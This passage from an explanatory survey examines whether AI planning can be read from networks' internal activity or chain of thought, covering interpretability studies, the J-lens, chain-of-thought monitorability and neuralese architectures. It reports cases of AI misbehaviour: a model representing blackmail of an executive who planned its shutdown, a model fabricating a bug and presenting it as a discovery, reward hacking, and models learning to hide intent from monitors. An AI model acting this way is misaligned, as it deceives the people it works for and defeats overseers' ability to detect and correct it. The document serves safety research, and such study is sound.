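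| Sandmann and colleagues | Leela; 8,648 puzzles it solved midway and then got wrong | Steering recovers 71.7% | Choosing chess concepts that could stand for safe play |

All of these researchers knew the rules of the game, and the chess researchers also knew the right answers. Jenner and colleagues discarded puzzles that Leela failed, because they wouldn't have known which line to look for. Sandmann and colleagues could study Leela's failures only because the puzzles came with solutions. Nobody would have a solution to compare with the internal activity of a planner that finds plans people can't.

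These networks are also easier to inspect because their layout matches the board. Each DRC channel is a map of the board, though it may be shifted by a square or two, and Leela has a set of numbers for every square. Researchers could therefore guess that information about the square h4 would be stored at the position for h4. A network that plans changes to a power grid might have no part that corresponds to a particular substation.

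The researchers knew what to look for, and this advantage may be the hardest to reproduce. Bush and colleagues guessed two concepts correctly. If they had guessed wrong, they would have had trouble telling whether weak probe results meant that the network had no plan or that they had tested the wrong concepts. Taufeeque and colleagues relied less on guessing because they read channels directly, but their labels still describe movements of boxes and a player that anyone can see on the screen.

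Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC that plays a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a transformer agent rewarded only at the end of a task can learn depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before backing up. The search also carries over from shallow trees to deep ones. This makes it more plausible that larger planners contain a recognisable search, but no more plausible that people could find it.

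### Could machines do the reading?

A more optimistic view is that these are early results of a method that researchers can automate. Work on Sokoban went from probes to a description of individual weights within about a year. Taufeeque and colleagues also wrote a simple program that labels channels by the future movements they predict, and used it to find similar structures in four more networks trained from different random starts. The program scored 73.7% at labelling the channels for box and player movement, on a measure that penalizes both missed channels and false alarms.

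*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a system to find circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, in the language model GPT-2 small. After training on 12 behaviours, the system could find circuits for new behaviours without another search, though these circuits were larger than those an ordinary search finds. GPT-2 small is about the size of Leela's network, so the experiment tests whether a machine can learn to find circuits at that size, but not in much larger models.

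In October 2026, Du and Chung reported a more direct test in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave AI agents a trained network and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, but withheld the findings. Six agents worked without human help or internet access in a simulated research community called Station. On average, they recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings (75.8%).

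The result calls for some caution because the two papers share an author, Stephen Chung, and a language model did most of the scoring, though a blinded expert largely agreed with its scores. The 2025 paper may also have been in the training data of the agents' underlying models. Memorization alone probably doesn't explain the score, because other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2%.

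Those other systems often failed because they chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start. The agents in Station chose better, which suggests that machines can take over some of the guessing that people did for Sokoban. But they were weaker at causal interventions and at explaining how the network builds its plans, and they missed that it searches from both ends. They could also assume that the question had a good answer, because Du and Chung had chosen a network in which people had already found a plan.

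## Can planning be read inside language models?

Bush and colleagues could list every label their Sokoban probes needed, because a player can only move or push boxes in four directions. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, whose plan may concern a rhyme, a computer program or a way to deceive its user. The plan also has no fixed length, and part of it may form in the text the model writes and part in its internal activity. Researchers who study the internal part have mostly used short texts, where they know in advance what a plan would have to contain.

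A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Like Leela's network, it is a transformer, but it has a set of numbers for each token instead of each square. Its computation at each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. It could therefore write coherent text without planning, by choosing each token to fit the text so far.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

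Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because the end of one line constrains the end of the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

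Single neurons are hard to read because most of them take part in several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained about 30 million substitute components, called features, to reproduce what the model's neurons do while only a few features are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, and the researchers labelled them by reading the texts that activate them. They then calculated which features strengthened which others on the way to a given word. For "rabbit", the result looked roughly like this:

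```
"it" in "grab it"  →  sounds that rhyme with "it"
                   →  "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break
                   →  "rabbit", at the end of the new line
```

This diagram describes the substitute components, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the line ended in "habit" and the words before it changed to fit the new ending. The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", since a comparison is an easy way to lead up to "rabbit". In another test, they suppressed both rhymes and added a feature for "green" taken from a different poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

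They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it leads sensibly to its last word.

This is good evidence that a word stored at the line break can direct the whole line. It doesn't show how often the model stores one on its own, because the researchers inserted the word in these 25 poems. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model wrote the rest without planning or the features they used missed the plan. The tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also copies which tokens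 each attention head attends to from the original run, without explaining why.

### Planning and improvising in other models

Nainani and colleagues gave the same opening line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes. But the features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, so by their causal test the model had improvised the rhyme rather than planned it.

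They then applied the test to 60 short Python exercises, all of which the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved. In one exercise, the program must sort a list of students' marks by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the code needs a "1". A feature for that "1" was active at the word "sorted", 11 tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket early and wrote a program that failed its tests.

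The researchers found planning in 13 exercises and improvisation in 11, but couldn't classify the other 36. In some of these, the later token already appeared in the prompt, so its feature might only have been a memory of the prompt. In others, suppression made the model write nonsense. These counts therefore don't give a rate of planning, even for this model on exercises it can solve.

Before instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it was preparing for both the "2" that the right formula needs and a minus sign that belongs to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model produced the right formula. This is a small example of what an inspectable interface might offer, a way to find a bad plan and remove it.

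The same exercise also shows how the test can mislead. The task is to find a tetrahedral number, and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. But the instructions mention what to find only after that word, and the model's activity at a word can't depend on later words. Disturbing the activity at "find" changed the program, but that activity can't have held a plan for the tetrahedral formula. A real plan may have formed at a later word.

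Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for planned rhymes in 14 open models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the coming rhyme word from activity at a single token, then tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break clearly did better than one at the first word of the new line. In ordinary prose, a similar probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

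They then ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in the rhyme word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". As in the chess work, they used activation patching, here on one token at a time, and counted how often the new line switched to the other rhyme. The table gives the percentages when they patched every layer.

| Model | Activity replaced at the rhyme word | Activity replaced at the line break |
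|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Five attention heads around layer 30 of its 62 layers move most of that information there from the rhyme word. The other models apparently retrieve it from the rhyme word itself each time they use it.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity that had almost no effect on which rhyme the model wrote. An interface built on that probe would often have shown the right rhyme as the model's plan, but editing the displayed plan would have had almost no effect on the rhyme.

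Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so their figures are rough. Their best single-layer result for Gemma-3-27B was 63%, plus or minus about 15 points. They also measured a change in rhyme sound, so the model may have stored "rhymes with fear" at the line break without yet having chosen "appear". That would be a constraint on the line and only part of a plan for it.

Other studies also find that planning far ahead is uncommon in open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a different intervention and, by Ma and Rui's account, found that most open models up to about 30 billion weights also keep the rhyme at the last word of the first line. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if one representation causes both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models do this one word ahead, as when a feature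 for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". On couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering them towards a planned word elicited some planning, and more in larger models, so the absence of planning in small models is weak evidence about the largest ones.

### The subject of the next paragraph

Looking for one word at a time would miss a plan that exists only as a general idea of what to write. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs from the activity of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, at the blank line before each paragraph. First, they copied the activity into a fresh run of the model with no other text and let it write. Second, they trained a linear map from the activity to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate program turned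 back into words.

The trained map produced text on a subject at least related to the real paragraph's 76% of the time. A model that started from nothing did so 4% of the time, and one that saw the paragraph's first ten tokens did so 51% of the time. But the trained map's text shared moderately detailed facts with the real paragraph in only 3% of cases. The copying method produced text on a related subject less often (43%) but shared such facts more often (15%), compared with 17% for a model that saw the first five tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues describe these results as a lookahead worth roughly five to ten tokens.

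Even that may overstate how much the model had planned. Each request briefly described the topics to cover, so the activity might contain the next paragraph's subject only because the request mentioned it. The copying experiment shows that the activity is enough to steer a fresh run towards the subject, but not that the original run relied on it, since the request was also available to that run.

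The results were weaker for complete answers. A trained map used the model's activity at the end of the request to recover an outline of the answer. The outline's subject matched at least loosely 61% of the time, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details with the real one. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, text decoded just before a paragraph break scored only 0.12 for similarity to the next paragraph, where 1 is identical, while text decoded at the break scored 0.48. The model seemed to prepare each paragraph only when it reached the break before it. But the method reads one token's activity at a time, so it could miss a longer plan spread over many tokens.

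### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The method turns a model's activity at any token into a ranked list of words, so nobody has to guess what a plan is about.

Let h be the activity at layer ℓ and token t. A small change to h alters the activity in the final layer, both at that token and at every later token t′. The derivative ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, called a Jacobian, records how much. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 texts:

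J_ℓ = 𝔼[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The model already has a matrix, W_U, that converts final activity into a score for each token it could write next. Putting the two together gives

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where "norm" rescales the activity and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The words at the top are those that h would tend to make the model say, now or later, in an average text. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the model is ready to say if the occasion arises, and it may never say those words in the text at hand.

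Each word has its own direction in the model's activity. The J-space is the set of activity patterns that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It explains at most 10% of the variation in activity, and it holds meaningful content only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. The "global workspace" in the title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once.

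Gurnee and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was on the lens's list at the start of the second line. When they swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, but they reported no change to earlier words.

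They also tested reasoning steps that don't appear in the model's output. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the intermediate step "spider", and that word appeared on the list. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

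A further test compared the J-space with the rest of the model's activity. The researchers built a representation of the unspoken step (such as "spider") without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, even though it made up only 10–15% of the representation. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the swap from altering the J-space. So for this kind of reasoning, the lens shows something the model uses.

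The model also does a lot that the lens doesn't show. In one task it had to continue a passage with lines of about equal width, so it needed some record of how many characters it had written. It broke its lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared on the lens's list, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared and the swap changed its answer. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary for general readers that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

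### What the lens would expose of a plan

The tests most relevant to an inspectable interface examine strategies that the model does not state. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens's list included "leverage" and "threatening". The list had also included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

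The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 (7%) when the researchers suppressed the words connected with recognising a test. The lens had therefore revealed useful information about what affected the model's behaviour. But "leverage" was on the list even though the model normally did not attempt blackmail, so the word shows only that the model represented blackmail as an option, not that it had adopted it.

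Another case is closer to catching a plan in progress. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was looking for a bug in some software, failed to find one, and decided to insert a fabricated bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared on the list as the model changed its approach, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had mentioned anything deceptive in its own text. A monitor that raised an alarm at that point would have given people a chance to stop the model, though very little time to do it.

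A list of words leaves out most of what makes something a plan. If a model were planning the drive to Ford, "Colne, Dale, flood" could mean a route through Colne or a decision to avoid it. The basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the J-space seems to hold few unrelated things at once. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at a time. A plan with twenty distinct steps would probably appear a few steps at a time, if at all.

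Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic thinking passes through the J-space. They warn that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour without using it, much as it breaks lines of text without using it. That would leave a safety gap, because training can make a behaviour well practised. There has also been little independent checking. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but Anthropic ran the large experiments on its own models.

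### Finding one plan and ruling out others

A search for hidden plans in a model will often find nothing. How much this should reassure people depends on how often the method misses plans. Suppose that one task in 100 involves a hidden plan and that a tool detects half of these plans, with no false alarms. When the tool finds nothing, the chance of a hidden plan is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.99), or about 0.5%, which is only half the 1% chance before the search.

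Nobody knows the detection rate, because nobody has a large collection of models whose plans are known. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and test whether a method finds it. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that graded it, and "reward" and "bias" appeared on the lens's list even for unrelated questions. This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which words to look for, and one success is weak evidence about what the lens would miss in a model whose aim nobody planted.

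Ruling out every other plan would require explaining the whole computation. Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams include "error nodes", which they can't interpret, for whatever their features fail to reproduce. The sets of features that Nainani and colleagues examined had to account for only 60% of a prediction. Much of what lies outside the J-space appears to be grammar and bookkeeping, so the unexplained part needn't contain anything sinister, but it is large enough to hold a second plan. A causal test does at least show when something else is at work, as in the 30% of poems where injecting a word didn't determine the ending.

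The table shows how far ahead researchers have read plans, and whether they showed that the model used them.

| Study | What they read | How far ahead | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | A rhyme word | 7 words in the rabbit couplet | Yes |
| *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* | A noun | 1 word | Yes |
| Nainani and colleagues | A token of code | 11 tokens in the sorting exercise | Yes, in 13 of 60 exercises |
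| Ma and Rui | A rhyme | About 8 tokens | Only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | The subject and a few details of a paragraph | Worth 5–10 tokens of text | Mostly untested |
| Gurnee and colleagues | A rhyme word, or an unspoken step in reasoning | One line, or one or two steps | Yes |

The best-supported readings therefore cover plans for about one line of verse or code. Anthropic's staff already give agents tasks that last for hours, and none of these studies has read a plan of that scale from a model's internal activity.

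A complete plan of that length may not exist in the model's internal activity. An agent can write down what it intends to do, then reread its notes and work out each step as it reaches it, as Gemma-2-9B seemed to do with its paragraphs. A result from Gurnee and colleagues is consistent with this. When they suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less of its ability to solve arithmetic problems if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer directly. Readings of internal activity may therefore be most useful for the short decisions between written steps, such as Opus 4.6's decision to invent a bug. Anyone who wanted to see the longer plan would then have to rely on what the model writes.

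## Does a model's written reasoning show its real plan?

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Developers already read this text, and it is the nearest thing now in use to an inspectable interface. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write long chains of thought. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's first convincing results from such training to mid-2023.

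Training mostly rewards a reasoning model for reaching the right answer, so the model learns to write whatever notes help it get there. Its chain of thought is more like scrap paper than like the displays that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky discussed, which a fixed routine prints or the AI composes afterwards to satisfy a listener. This holds only if nobody rewards the model for how the notes read. Scrap paper can be revealing because its writer needed it, but it can also leave out most of what the writer was thinking. Unlike the statements of Scientist AI's Explainer, the notes also lack probabilities that ordinary code could check.

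Even an unfaithful chain of thought can be monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to detect something specific about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. For example, a route planner might write a false reason for preferring Colne in its notes but also write "don't mention the flood".

### When a model has to write things down

In a transformer, each token passes up through a fixed stack of layers, probably around 100 in the largest current models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Each layer can use results only from the layers below it, which limits how many steps can build on one another before the model has to write something. Once the model writes an intermediate result, that result enters at the bottom of the stack, and all the layers can work on it.

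The A* search from Ashby to Ford took five steps, each using figures from the step before. Suppose a network needs ten layers per step. With 100 layers, it could do ten steps in a single pass, so it could finish that search and write only the route. A search of 1,000 steps would need 10,000 layers, so the same network would have to write down its progress at least every ten steps, and a person could read which towns it had considered. The network might find a method with fewer dependent steps, but the limit would apply to that method too.

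Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint statement by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They claim that for sufficiently difficult tasks transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what the models write there. The claim about memory follows from the architecture, while the claim about understanding depends on the model's tendency to use words as people do, which it learned by predicting human text. The architecture would not stop it from using ordinary words as a private code.

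The argument also shows only that some of the reasoning must be written down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write out the harmless part and do the incriminating part internally. A model would surely need many written steps to plan the rebuilding of a power grid, but it might need only a few layers of its network to decide to hide one of the plan's risks.

On easier tasks a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. The text may then describe what the network did, or it may merely accompany an answer that the network had already settled on. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests that Lanham and colleagues devised to tell these cases apart. For a model that recommends a route, they would work like this:

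1. Ask for the route without letting the model reason first. If it gives the same route, it may not have needed the reasoning.
2. Put a mistake into the reasoning, such as "Colne to Dale is 50 km", and have the model continue. If it still recommends that road, it probably isn't relying on what it wrote.
3. Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the route changes, the model was using something other than the meaning.
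4. Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the route survives, the words didn't matter.

These four tests are causal interventions on text, which are far easier to carry out than interventions on a model's internal activity. They can show that the notes affect the answer, but a model that passes all four might still be acting on something it never wrote down.

### Whether models mention the hints they used

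To find out whether a chain of thought leaves out a real cause of an answer, researchers need to know one such cause, and it is easiest to supply it themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, note the model's answer, and ask again with a hint that favours a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses hints of the form "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint was probably the reason, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

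In 2025, Anthropic ran this kind of test on reasoning models and reported the results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Korbak and colleagues cite the paper among their evidence that chains of thought are incomplete. Chua and Evans had already compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), using questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When a cue had influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. Reasoning training may therefore help a good deal, but R1 still left out a known cause of its answer in about two in five cases.

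Chua and Evans also found evidence that reward models make answers less faithful. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Yudkowsky feared a similar problem from a planner that scores its explanations by the listener's reaction, though here developers built that reaction into training.

How often a model acknowledges using a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps it mentions a bad hint because it finds something to dispute, and uses a good one without comment. A single faithfulness rate therefore can't describe a model, and a planner's notes may be least informative about the assumptions it accepted without question.

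*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to a real argument for B, which the chain of thought then reports accurately. This is a fair objection to counting every omission as deceit. But the experiments used three ordinary models with 3 to 8 billion weights, so they may not tell us much about reasoning models. And someone checking a plan for outside influence would still want to know about the professor's opinion.

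A model's written reasoning can also differ from its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies cases of this in reasoning models with publicly available weights. A user who sees only the finished plan could miss something the model wrote down while preparing it.

Korbak and colleagues' more basic complaint is that this type of test mostly uses simple questions, which the model could answer without writing anything. The test therefore measures how inclined a model is to think out loud, rather than what it would have to reveal to work out a long plan.

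### Reading the notes for signs of trouble

An incomplete account of a model's reasoning can be enough to catch misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one OpenAI model monitor the reasoning of another, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. The monitor looked for reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Reading the chain of thought could catch this far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

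This bears directly on whether people can supervise planners more capable than themselves. The weaker model succeeded partly because the stronger one wrote out so plainly what it was doing. Korbak and colleagues quote lines from various experiments, such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", that people can understand without following the programming.

Chains of thought have also helped investigators after an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test. Peter Wildeford, of the think tank AI Policy Network, told Fortune that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor*). This helps people learn from an attack, but an interface for approving plans has to reveal the problem before the plan is carried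 out.

*Monitoring monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing. In the accompanying post, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI reported that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. It also followed two of its large training runs and concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not meaningfully reduce monitorability on average. But on some tasks that the model could do with less reasoning, its written reasoning got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

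Korbak and colleagues called this an opportunity that might not last and named several things that could end it. Each has since become a practical question.

### When training judges the reasoning

If a grader reads a model's notes during training and deducts points for "Let's hack", the model can avoid the penalty by no longer hacking or by hacking without writing about it. The grader can't tell which of these it has rewarded. Baker and colleagues warned that strong pressure of this kind could teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving. Penalties for length or style are milder, but they also give the model a reason to write something other than what helps it solve the problem.

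Developers can apply this pressure unintentionally. The same weights produce the notes and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may also change the notes. If people see the notes when they rate answers, their ratings will reflect the notes too. If developers use the notes to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, they remove the kinds of cheating that models write about, and over several training runs the kinds they don't write about will remain.

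OpenAI says it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, but in 2026 it found that it had not fully kept to this practice. According to its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in a limited amount of the training for some released models. The company fixed the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

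That is reassuring about those models but weak evidence about the practice itself. The exposure was limited and wasn't designed as an experiment, so it can't show how much grading would be too much. It does show that a company can break its own rule without noticing, even for models it later releases.

Even if graders never see a model's written reasoning, rewarding only correct answers could still change how the model writes it. Korbak and colleagues feared that more of this training would let reasoning drift away from readable English. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues instead that training on answers a program can check makes reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect.

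A March 2026 study seemed to support the view that a model's written reasoning shows its real plan. Researchers from OpenAI and several universities tested whether models can shape their reasoning on request, for instance by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. A model that can't do this would presumably have trouble disguising a plan. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that success rates on over 14,000 tasks ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models under 10%. One OpenAI model, told to avoid "XOR", used it, wrote "Oops", and used it four more times. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. Further training on checkable answers reduced models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten.

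OpenAI announced the result as *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026). By November its researchers were less comfortable, having found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, as can training on text written by other models. The two findings needn't conflict, because "reinforcement learning" covers many training recipes. But developers can't assume that training on answers alone will keep a model's written reasoning candid.

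### More thinking between words

Models need to write down less of their reasoning as they get better at working without notes. The November study found that models with lower perplexity do better at problems when they aren't allowed to write out their reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and lowering it is the main aim of the first stage of training. Ordinary progress therefore reduces the need for notes, even if no developer aims for that. In the invented route example, this is like each step of the search needing five layers instead of ten, so the network could take twice as many steps between notes.

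Changing the architecture can make a model's reasoning unreadable more abruptly. A looped transformer passes a token through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. Other designs go further and feed the network's final activations back in as input, in place of a written token. Each reasoning step is then a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Researchers call such reasoning "neuralese".

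Engineers find reasoning in vectors attractive because each token of text carries little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 131,072. Most of that capacity may go unused, but the model no longer has to express each intermediate result as a word, so people can no longer read those results directly.

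Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how far a design has moved in this direction. It breaks the computation into elementary operations, each combining two numbers into one, and counts the longest chain of them that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per token and room for s tokens of text, the length is roughly

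L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ s⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An invented network with L = 100, d = 8,192 and s = 131,072 has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Changing how it reasons changes the figure as follows.

| How the network reasons | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|
| Writes every intermediate result as text | 8,600 |
| Runs all its layers three times per token | 25,800 |
| Passes on 1,000 intermediate results as vectors | 8,600,000 |

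The figure in the top row stays the same however much text the network writes. Redwood Research found no openly available reasoning model above 17,000, and little growth in recent years. A loop makes it easy to add depth, although it isn't necessarily a problem, since running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 once.

### GPT-6 Astra

These questions became urgent when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. Two days earlier, *The Information* had reported that part of Astra's architecture was looped. Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki didn't deny this, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which dates from 2023 and wrote no long chains of thought. If so, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, and it isn't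 a neuralese model. But a factor of two still matters, because Redwood Research equates a doubling of depth with years of growth in ordinary designs.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A clean-looking chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it was for Sol. But the evidence comes largely from adversarial tests, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, so the finding doesn't show that Astra hides plans in ordinary use. OpenAI called preserving monitorability a core research goal, and concluded that developers also need ways of auditing models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

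Outsiders can't yet tell how much the loop contributed. Redwood Research says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly, but that the cause is unclear. Pachocki said he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The November study partly supports both views, since it found that some architectural changes and better pretraining each improve reasoning without notes.

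That study predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. It relies on two indirect measures that the researchers call imperfect: how well a model reasons without notes and how well it controls its notes. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their notes were no better at evading monitors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even harder to monitor in some tests, which is consistent with the prediction.

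### Readable reasoning as a requirement

Opaque depth is a good candidate for a requirement because an inspector can check it. Developers can calculate it from the design before training, without relying on the model's cooperation. A regulator or an industry body could set a maximum. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Kahn's readers that the reported change to Astra breached "one of the few redlines" in the industry, which suggests that an informal rule already existed.

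Such a limit would keep models from reasoning at length in vectors, but it wouldn't remove the other pressures. A better-trained network can do more within the same depth, and a shallow network can still learn to write misleading reasoning. Redwood Research accepts this and wants developers to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released scoring code and most of OpenAI's test data so that other companies could run those tests.

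Developers may also be able to train for readability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. In standard notation the quantity is

I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C),

where X is the prompt, C the chain of thought, Y the output, and H the reader's uncertainty in bits. Suppose a prompt leaves two outputs equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading the notes lets someone predict the output with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the notes supplied 0.53. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool.

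The method improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that researchers had trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. This is the most direct evidence so far that developers can restore lost monitorability. However, notes that reveal the output early would score well on this measure even if they left out the reason for it.

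The main drawback of readable reasoning is that it takes more computing power. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation to answer, and OpenAI calls the difference a "monitorability tax". Kahn also cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. At the top of that range, a company using the standard design would need ten times as much computing power for the same result. Those figures come from research on the technique, not from Astra, whose savings OpenAI hasn't published.

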